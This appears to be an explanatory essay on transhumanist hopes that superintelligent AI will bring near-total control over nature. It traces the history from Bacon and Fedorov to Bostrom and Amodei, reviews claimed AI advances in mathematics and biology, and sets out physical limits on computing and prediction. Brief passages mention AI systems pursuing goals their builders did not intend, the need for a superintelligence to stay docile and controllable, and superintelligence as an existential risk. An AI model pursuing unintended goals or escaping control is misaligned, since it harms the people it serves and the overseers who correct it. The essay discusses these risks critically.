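# Transhumanist hopes of using AI to gain near-total control over nature, and the risks

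## What the hope is and where it came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, disease and low intelligence. Some transhumanists hope that artificial intelligence will bring civilisation close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible, possibly within the lifetimes of people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this condition technological maturity. The AI they have in mind is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting it within the first third of this century.

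Bostrom published the definition of maturity in the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The definition covers only capabilities, so a civilisation that knows how to stop ageing but decides against it is as mature as one that goes ahead. It refers to economic productivity, which is how much a society can make from the labour, energy and materials it has, and to control over nature, which is the ability to predict physical, biological and mental processes and steer them to a chosen outcome. A weather service that can forecast a hurricane five days ahead but cannot divert it has prediction without control. Because mental processes count as part of nature here, a mature civilisation might also be able to adjust a person's moods and memories.

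"Close to the feasible maximum" is much weaker than omnipotence. Physical law and the matter and energy within reach limit what a mature civilisation can do, and Bostrom requires only that it come near that limit. Nobody knows how high the limit is. If no physically possible medicine could cure some disease, people in a fully mature civilisation could still die of it. Maturity also doesn't mean that things have gone well. Bostrom used the term to sort disasters into four kinds. Humanity might go extinct before maturity or stagnate short of it, but it might also reach maturity in a form that is terribly and permanently flawed, or reach it in good order and then ruin everything.

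So we can know that a civilisation is mature without knowing who or what steers it, or what ordinary life in it is like. Two more terms describe these things. Machine goals are the objectives that an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, actually pursues, whether or not anyone intended them. For example, the owners of a video service may want viewers to be glad they watched, but if their software picks clips by minutes watched, the machine goal is minutes watched.

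The lifeworld is the shared everyday world of meanings, habits and relationships that people take for granted when they act and talk together. Edmund Husserl, the German founder of phenomenology, made the word a philosophical term in the 1930s. He meant the world as people live in it before any science measures it. People know a field as somewhere to walk or graze cattle before they know it as an area in square metres, and geometry had to start from fields of that kind. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas gave the word a more social sense, as the background understanding that makes conversation possible. When a nurse asks a patient whether her daughter is coming on Sunday, both already know what daughters, Sundays and visits are, though neither could write down all of what they know. Habermas worried that markets and bureaucracies were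 displacing this understanding.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about AI and nature comes from mixing up three claims of very different strength. The relief claim is that AI will remove particular hardships, such as a given cancer or the cost of clean power. Anyone can check this claim one hardship at a time, without taking a view on ultimate limits. The maturity claim is that AI will bring technological maturity, meaning that little room for improvement remains in any field. The wish claim is that people could then make the world almost any way they wish.

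A drug against Alzheimer's disease would count as relief, whereas the maturity claim extends to controlling ageing itself. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, a short 2009 chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of technology, estimates that people would live roughly a thousand years on average if their yearly risk of dying stayed at its age-20 level. That average corresponds to a constant risk of one in a thousand per year. Accidents and violence would still kill everyone eventually. The hope of never dying, or of bringing back a dead grandmother, depends on the wish claim.

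Getting from relief to maturity requires a general premise about technology, which Bostrom (2009) supplied in *The Future of Humanity*, a longer essay with the same title as the handbook chapter. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that better instruments and general understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or somebody achieves the same capability another way. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physics but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might go on doing research forever and never develop some technology that they could have developed. The conjecture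 does not refer to AI or give a date.

The step from maturity to the wish claim is shakier, and Bostrom himself gives reasons to doubt it. He points out that having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He also declines to call the growth of capability "progress", because it is an open question whether more capability makes things better. Moreover, no amount of power over matter can grant some wishes to everybody, such as the wish to be taller than average. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives extra height as an example of a merely positional benefit, one that helps a person only so far as others lack it.

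### From Salomon's House to the singularity

Histories of this hope usually start with Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher. In his unfinished story *New Atlantis* (Francis Bacon Research Trust edition, 2026), set on an imaginary island, a Father of the island's research college, Salomon's House, says its purpose is the knowledge of causes and "the effecting of all things possible". Bostrom would set about the same limit four centuries later. The fellows of the college prolong life with a liquid they call Water of Paradise. They create new kinds of animals and know beforehand which creature a given mixture will yield. They also warn cities of coming plagues and earthquakes. People do all of this work. Bacon lists thirty-six posts, from the twelve fellows who sail abroad under false nationalities to collect foreign experiments to the three who turn results into axioms. The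 fellows decide among themselves which discoveries to publish, and they keep some of the unpublished ones even from the state.

In Part 6 of *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes suggested that a new science could make human beings "masters and possessors of nature". The French has *comme* ("as it were") before the phrase, but people who quote him tend to drop it. An UnHerd essay that attacks the whole tradition also drops it, and adds that Descartes thought technology might make us immortal. Descartes himself wrote more carefully of freedom from countless illnesses, and perhaps also from the weakening that comes with old age.

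Of everyone in this history, Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox religious thinker, comes closest to the pure form of the wish claim. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he argued that people die because they neglect a God-given duty to regulate nature. His remedy was a "common task" in which all sciences and all religions would unite to literally raise all the dead. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished *voskresenie*, the resurrection that believers await from God, from *voskreshenie*, a raising of the dead that people carry out themselves. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) stresses that Fedorov saw this as a debt that the living collectively owe. In a letter at the front of the English selection of his writings, *What was man created for?* (1990), a friend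 assures the recipient that the plan is "not as crazy as it sounds", but says they have never shared it.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and communist, set out a secular programme in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). The three enemies of reason in his title are physical nature, the human body and human psychology. The stars, he wrote in a passage quoted by UnHerd, "will be turned into efficient heat engines". Human bodies would get new sense organs for radio waves and X-rays. Scientific experts would govern, and might keep the rest of humanity on Earth in a zoo so well run that the inhabitants never noticed. The UnHerd essay calls the book demonic and selects its quotations unsympathetically, but they are Bernal's own words, and they combine mastery over nature and mastery over other people in one plan. Five years earlier, in *Icarus* (1924), Bertrand Russell had argued, in Bostrom's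 summary, that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly help people to harm one another.

The history of eugenics proved Russell right. Bostrom recounts that US authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and that the German programme went on to systematic murder. After the war, many optimists who now distrusted grand social plans moved their hopes to science and technology. The biologist Julian Huxley named the outlook transhumanism in 1957, though the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used the word in 1940. Huxley claimed that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, as only scattered individuals had done before, and still remain human. He did not give thinking machines a special role in this.

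In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Those could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Bostrom's history ends the quotation there, but Good's sentence continues with the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

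The Extropians turned these scattered ideas into a movement. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute, in California, in 1992. More drew up a list of principles that included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "intelligent technology". He saw Bacon as a forerunner and, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, proposed a new calendar that would count its years from Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620. But More's word "boundless", which neither Bacon nor Bostrom uses, removes any upper limit on the hope.

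Forecasters added dates to these hopes. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, argued in 2005 that exponential trends in computing and other fields would lead to a "singularity" before the middle of the century, after which technological change would outrun ordinary human affairs. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to free the movement from what critics saw as its cultishness. Bostrom mostly tidied the idea itself. He replaced boundless expansion with expansion up to a maximum, and separated the question of what people could do from whether it would be good.

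### What changed when machines became the means

For most of this history, people expected only later generations to benefit. Benjamin Franklin wished that someone could preserve him in a cask of Madeira and wake him a century later to see what had become of America, but he supposed that he lived too near the infancy of science for it to work. Under the Completion Conjecture, a person in Franklin's position might still never benefit, since "eventually" could mean ten thousand years. If Good's argument is sound, however, a machine that does research and can also improve itself might do centuries of work in decades or less. A woman of forty would then have a personal stake in technologies that physics allows but nobody has yet built.

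The other change is that machines would do the work. Salomon's House relied on human fellows, Fedorov's common task on all of humanity, and Bernal's future on scientific experts. The worries about such people were about ordinary human motives, such as ambition or secrecy, but a research staff of machines may have goals that are nothing like what its builders intended. Bacon could rely on an oath to bind his fellows, whereas Good added a proviso that the machine be docile in the same sentence that announced the last invention. The change also poses a problem for Fedorov's view that raising the dead is a duty, since it is hard to see how the living could fulfil that duty by letting a machine do it for them.

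Good's argument also has a gap, one that human science never had to fill all at once. His reasoning leads to better and better designers of machines, but getting from there to cures, materials and a steady climate requires an account of how thinking, however good, turns into control of physical matter. In the 1980s the favourite answer was molecular nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that the difference between coal and diamond, or between a tumour and healthy tissue, lies in how the atoms are arranged, and that tiny machines could rearrange them. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley replied that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom judged in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but acknowledged that little research money was going into anything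 like Drexler's machines.

### Who holds which claim today

The relief claim has spread far beyond transhumanism. Heads of AI companies regularly make it without calling themselves transhumanists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has forecast decades of biomedical progress within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked of curing all disease. It is easy to move from this claim to the maturity claim. In a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI listed the discovery of all of physics alongside repairing the climate as coming triumphs. According to UnHerd, the investor Peter Thiel says he once heard Hassabis and Elon Musk disagree over which project was the most important in the world, superhuman AI or the settlement of other planets, neither of which aims to relieve a particular hardship.

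Not all transhumanists are committed to the maturity claim. Bostrom argues that transhumanism does not depend on radical technologies such as superintelligence or nanotechnology, because genetic screening of embryos, memory drugs and prosthetics already give transhumanists enough to debate. He also reports that some transhumanists think the singularity is likely, while others expect that AI will never bring very sudden change. Pearce hopes mainly for the abolition of suffering in humans and other animals, with "gradients of bliss" replacing pain as our motivation to act. Careful writers seldom assert the full wish claim. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes something close to it in order to ask what people would do with themselves if it came true.

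Many of the same people think the attempt could end in catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. In his handbook chapter, he recalls his earlier view that it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster this century below 25 percent, and he names superintelligent machines among the possible causes. He concedes that published estimates may be too high, since people who find the threats severe are more likely to write books about them.

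A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots, calls Bostrom's conception of existential risk "un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat to avert, when a transhumanist should see it as an opportunity. That seems to get Bostrom's reasoning backwards. In his 2013 paper, he argues that the more a mature civilisation could achieve, the more reason there is for caution, because permanently losing the chance of one would be worse.

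## How superintelligence is supposed to bring nature under control

Advocates describe several steps from Good's intelligence explosion to control over nature. AI systems would improve their successors until they surpassed human researchers, and their owners would then run many fast copies to work on science in general. The copies would invent widely useful tools, such as ways to reprogram living cells or build objects atom by atom. People would then have to build those tools in large numbers and use them. Much of this depends on things besides thinking, such as how fast cells divide or whether anyone will pay for a factory.

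### From better machines to better tools

How far self-improvement goes depends on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how strongly the problem resists that effort. Suppose the system does all the research itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = kI, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each year. Good showed why the machine's own effort would count, but he had no estimate of recalcitrance, so his argument didn't establish that there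 would be an "explosion".

Copying is less speculative, because a company that has trained a model can run many copies of it. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) assumes that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. At ten times human speed, one million copies would do as much thinking as ten million people. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for weeks. It would have no body, but it could order materials, operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell human staff what to do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeats the definition in a later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He thinks these systems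 would probably build more powerful ones, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because shortages of other things would limit what the extra intelligence could do.

Advocates put most weight on tools that are very general or that can copy themselves. A technique for editing any gene could help with thousands of diseases, while a new drug usually helps with a few. Drexler's molecular manufacturing would be similarly general for materials. If machines could build copies of themselves from materials around them, output would no longer depend on the number of factory workers. If one machine and all its descendants each made a copy once a year, there would be about a million machines after twenty years. A self-replicating probe would do the same in space, mining an asteroid to build copies of itself and sending them to other stars. The doubling stops when materials or energy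 run out, or when copying errors accumulate. Living things already reproduce this way, but no engineer has yet built a machine that can copy itself starting from raw ore.

One of the tools is mind emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells affect one another, and run the resulting model on a computer. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, an imagined future being advises its human reader to find ways to move the mind to "more durable media". Emulation would also speed up the earlier steps, since the owner of one emulated chemist could run a thousand copies of her.

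### Where the chain is supposed to end

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, writes of "near magical technological powers" and supposes that at technological maturity human nature becomes "entirely malleable". His list of what a mature civilisation could do includes:

- manufacturing with atomic precision;
- self-replicating probes that travel at a good fraction of the speed of light;
- cures for all diseases, the reversal of ageing, and the revival of people whose bodies someone froze after death;
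- uploaded minds, and simulations that nobody could tell from reality;
- precise control of mood, motivation and personality.

*Deep Utopia* calls control over oneself "autopotency", which ToSummarise's *New Book Summary* explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book gives more everyday examples, in which nanobots would keep the body in condition and an AI would edit the brains of people who wanted to know a subject without studying it. Bostrom had already suggested in his 2009 essay that drugs and other neurotechnologies might let people adjust their romantic attachments and moral character.

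Bostrom made this list by asking what physics seems to permit. That is a reasonable way to guess at the limits of what is possible, but nobody has a design for most of these things, and the list doesn't show how long any of them would take.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included AI). By 2045, he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. People would merge with it through nanobots that connected their brains to outside computers. He kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In the last of his six epochs of history, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation until the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil sees this as more or less where history is heading, whereas Bostrom describes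 what a civilisation could do if it chose to.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei worked through the chain for biology and gave a numerical estimate. He takes a position between two views he rejects, that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and that it would add very little because data and social habits limit progress. To find that position, he borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

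Amodei names five things that could limit a superintelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power would let people predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Fifth, physical laws set a maximum speed for travel and a minimum energy for erasing a bit of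 information.

He thinks only the laws of physics are absolute limits, and that over the years intelligence can find ways around many of the others, for instance by developing experiments on cells in a dish to replace those on live animals.

Amodei's forecast for biology starts from the claim that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

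He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. And successful projects often start as afterthoughts with little money, so funding can't be the whole explanation.

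These reasons are suggestive, but they don't come close to establishing a factor of ten. A scientist who makes one big discovery attracts money and good students, which make a second more likely regardless of her talent. CRISPR also looks like an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many bacterial curiosities, most of which have never led to a treatment. Amodei presents the number as a guess.

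He expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. These predictions mostly fit the relief claim, though on a huge scale. What he calls biological freedom, where people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction, is closer to the maturity claim. He considers mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but leaves it out of his 5-to-10-year forecast.

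### What waiting does to the speed of research

Why tenfold, and not a hundredfold? Amodei's answer is that experiments take time and some have to follow others, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, and suppose AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

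Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel processors in 1967, but it also applies to research. If researchers on a ten-year project spend one year waiting for experiments and nine years thinking, writing and planning, the project would still take a year with infinitely fast thought, a tenfold speedup at most.

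| Share of time spent waiting | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The bottom row should worry optimists about medicine. Amodei himself says that animal experiments can take months and human ones years, so waiting seems to take up more than half the time in many biology projects. A tenfold speed-up therefore looks out of reach.

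But the formula describes a single project with a fixed plan, and Amodei relies on changing both. Better researchers could choose better experiments. If they needed four six-month rounds instead of ten, the waiting would fall from five years to two. Researchers could also run many projects at once. A hundred five-year projects run in parallel would still finish within five years, so the field's output could rise enormously even though no single patient group would get its own cure much sooner. This parallel work would require discoveries that don't depend on one another, and Amodei thinks most major discoveries meet that condition.

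Amodei says little about the physical resources that parallel work would need. Running a hundred times as many projects would take roughly a hundred times as many laboratory benches, mice and trial volunteers, which AI copies in a datacenter don't supply, unless cheaper methods replace them. Ageing is even harder to study, because a trial of whether people live to 150 would take longer than most researchers' careers. Amodei concedes that we might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing that we had. He therefore hopes for reliable biomarkers of ageing, bodily measurements that would let researchers test treatments without waiting for participants to die.

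### Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

The chain should run fastest in mathematics, because a proof requires no laboratory work, and AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. In 2025, a group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. That October, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. For a later set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model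 with the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

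Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half had gone out without full verification. These figures don't quite agree and may count different things. Within about a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty from his own area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he judged seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal check. However, Andrew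 Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable.

Even after a perfect Lean check, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and that the answer matters, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* also points out. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

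Checking and understanding mathematical proofs now seems to take longer than finding them. An advocate could answer that machines will take over the checking too. For its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, OpenAI reported 88 hours of work by the model and then only 17 for formalising and verifying the result. People can also rely on a proof that is unpleasant to read. But the Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and even a correct proof about them would not by itself help anyone divert a hurricane.

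### Biology, where the results have to work in a test tube

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search and that the company narrowed 3,500 candidates to twenty. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Amodei wrote that he suspected the system was a new gene-editing mechanism.

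Nobody yet knows what the system does. The researchers haven't shown that it edits genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Anthropic acknowledges in NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* that earlier research had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the pattern beside it. Human scientists gave the agents their initial direction and did the laboratory experiments.

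Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. He worries that later models were trained on this material. Anthropic replied that Claude did not train on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

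There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. If it didn't, the agents found in less than a day something that a specialist group had also thought worth years of study, which would be good evidence that many fast copies can speed up a search. If Mestre's material did reach the model, the case is much weaker evidence. Either way, finding out what the enzymes do will require laboratory experiments, which the copies can't run at a hundred times human speed.

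A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of practical tasks modelled on the steps virologists take to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). With so few people succeeding, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Still, although those models were good at answering written questions about biology, they didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Amodei's scenario is different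 because his virtual biologists would direct trained staff and robots.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this whole chain of reasoning rests on confusing intelligence with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but far more power over nature because of tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. A machine that thinks better than we do therefore doesn't automatically have more power, and people can decide how much to give it.

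Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through society, and they argue that each has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and changed how their staff worked. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and most slowly where mistakes could kill people.

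Amodei's framework already includes some of this, because his limiting factors are things that intelligence needs before it can have effects. He would reply that intelligence and power become hard to separate once the intelligent system can act. His virtual biologist designs experiments, has people or robots carry them out, and invents new methods when the old ones are too slow. The blogger Scott Alexander, responding for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), added that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. A doctor can consult a chatbot without waiting for her hospital to rebuild anything. Redesigning factories for electricity also took decades partly because few people knew how to do it, and millions of capable AI copies would remove that shortage.

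The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project in which both sides agreed that an AI able to replace people in all kinds of work would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is about whether such a system is close.

The electricity precedent is also a bigger problem for some parts of the hope than for others. Bostrom's Completion Conjecture sets no deadline, so a delay like the forty years spent rearranging factories would not undermine it. The delay would matter more to a forty-year-old who hopes to benefit personally, since she would be eighty by then. Amodei gives some reason to expect a shorter wait for medicine, because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists, and the COVID vaccines won approval in nine months. His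 example of nuclear power suggests that cheap energy may take longer.

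## What would stay beyond control

These delays would all end eventually, but other limits would remain however intelligent the machines became. Some come from physics, others come from the difficulty of predicting and computing, and the hardest to overcome come from other people who want different things.

### The speed of light and the second law

Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent today will never reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could affect things up to 16.5 billion light years away, whereas we can observe things up to 46.4 billion light years away. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe are within reach, and the share is shrinking. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep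 Field are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are today. Ord estimates that our own small group of galaxies will be cut off from everything else in about 150 billion years. All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, which he warns is not settled.

Kurzweil's universe that "wakes up" would therefore leave out at least 95 percent of the galaxies now in view. Distance would also weaken control over the places that could be reached, since a message takes more than four years to get to even the nearest star and a reply takes just as long. But the speed of light doesn't limit hopes for a cure for cancer or a much longer life.

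Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, doesn't fall. So no engine can keep running just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that seemed to get round this by knowledge alone. His "demon" watches the molecules in a box of gas and works a small door, letting fast molecules go one way and slow ones the other. One side heats up, the other cools down, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

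The puzzle lasted almost a century. As Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, explain, the solution lies in the demon's memory, which it must clear before it can start again. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. For one bit, the heat Q is

Q ≥ k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. On average, the demon spends at least as much energy on clearing its memory as it gained by sorting. So even a superintelligence that could track every molecule in a room couldn't get free power from it.

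The second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule out repairing the body, so ending ageing remains possible. A refrigerator cools its contents by warming the kitchen, and a body could likewise stay in good order as long as it had a supply of energy and somewhere to release heat. Raising the dead looks much harder. When a brain decays, the information that made it that person's brain disperses into the motions of countless molecules, and some of the resulting heat leaves Earth as infrared light that nothing can overtake. Unless somebody had preserved the brain, the person's family could probably hope only for a likeness built from letters, photographs and memories.

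### How much a computer could do

Landauer's bound also limits computing, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that modern computers use about a billion times more energy than the bound requires. In principle, the same electricity could support about a billion times as much computing before engineers reached it. They might even get past it, because it applies only to steps that lose information. Landauer expected most real computation to need many such steps. In 1973, however, Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into one that could also run backwards, as *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts. A reversible computation loses no information, so the bound doesn't apply to it. A real machine would still make errors, and removing them takes energy.

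Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram laptop with a volume of one litre. Using E = mc<sup>2</sup>, which gives about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, he calculated a maximum of about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second and about 10<sup>31</sup> bits of memory.

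This laptop is impractical because, to use all its memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would give off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds that are a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. Lloyd's lower estimate, for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores bits on its atomic nuclei, is about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. A hundred thousand of today's AI chips, at very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second each, together perform about 10<sup>20</sup>.

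These bounds make Max More's "boundless expansion" impossible, at least for any fixed amount of matter and energy, but they exclude almost nothing that people alive today hope for.

### Why forecasts run out

Chaos limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within one kilometre, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1,000 kilometres. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so her forecast lasts about twenty days. If she then gets data a thousand times better, the error starts at one metre and needs another ten doublings to reach a kilometre, so her forecast lasts only about twenty days longer.

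Data that are better by a factor F extend the forecast by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>F days. To forecast a year ahead, a forecaster would need to start with an error of about 10<sup>−49</sup> metres, far smaller than a proton, which is about 10<sup>−15</sup> metres across. Yet simple chaos of this kind sets no fixed limit on how far ahead she could forecast, because mathematically, at least, better data always extend the forecast.

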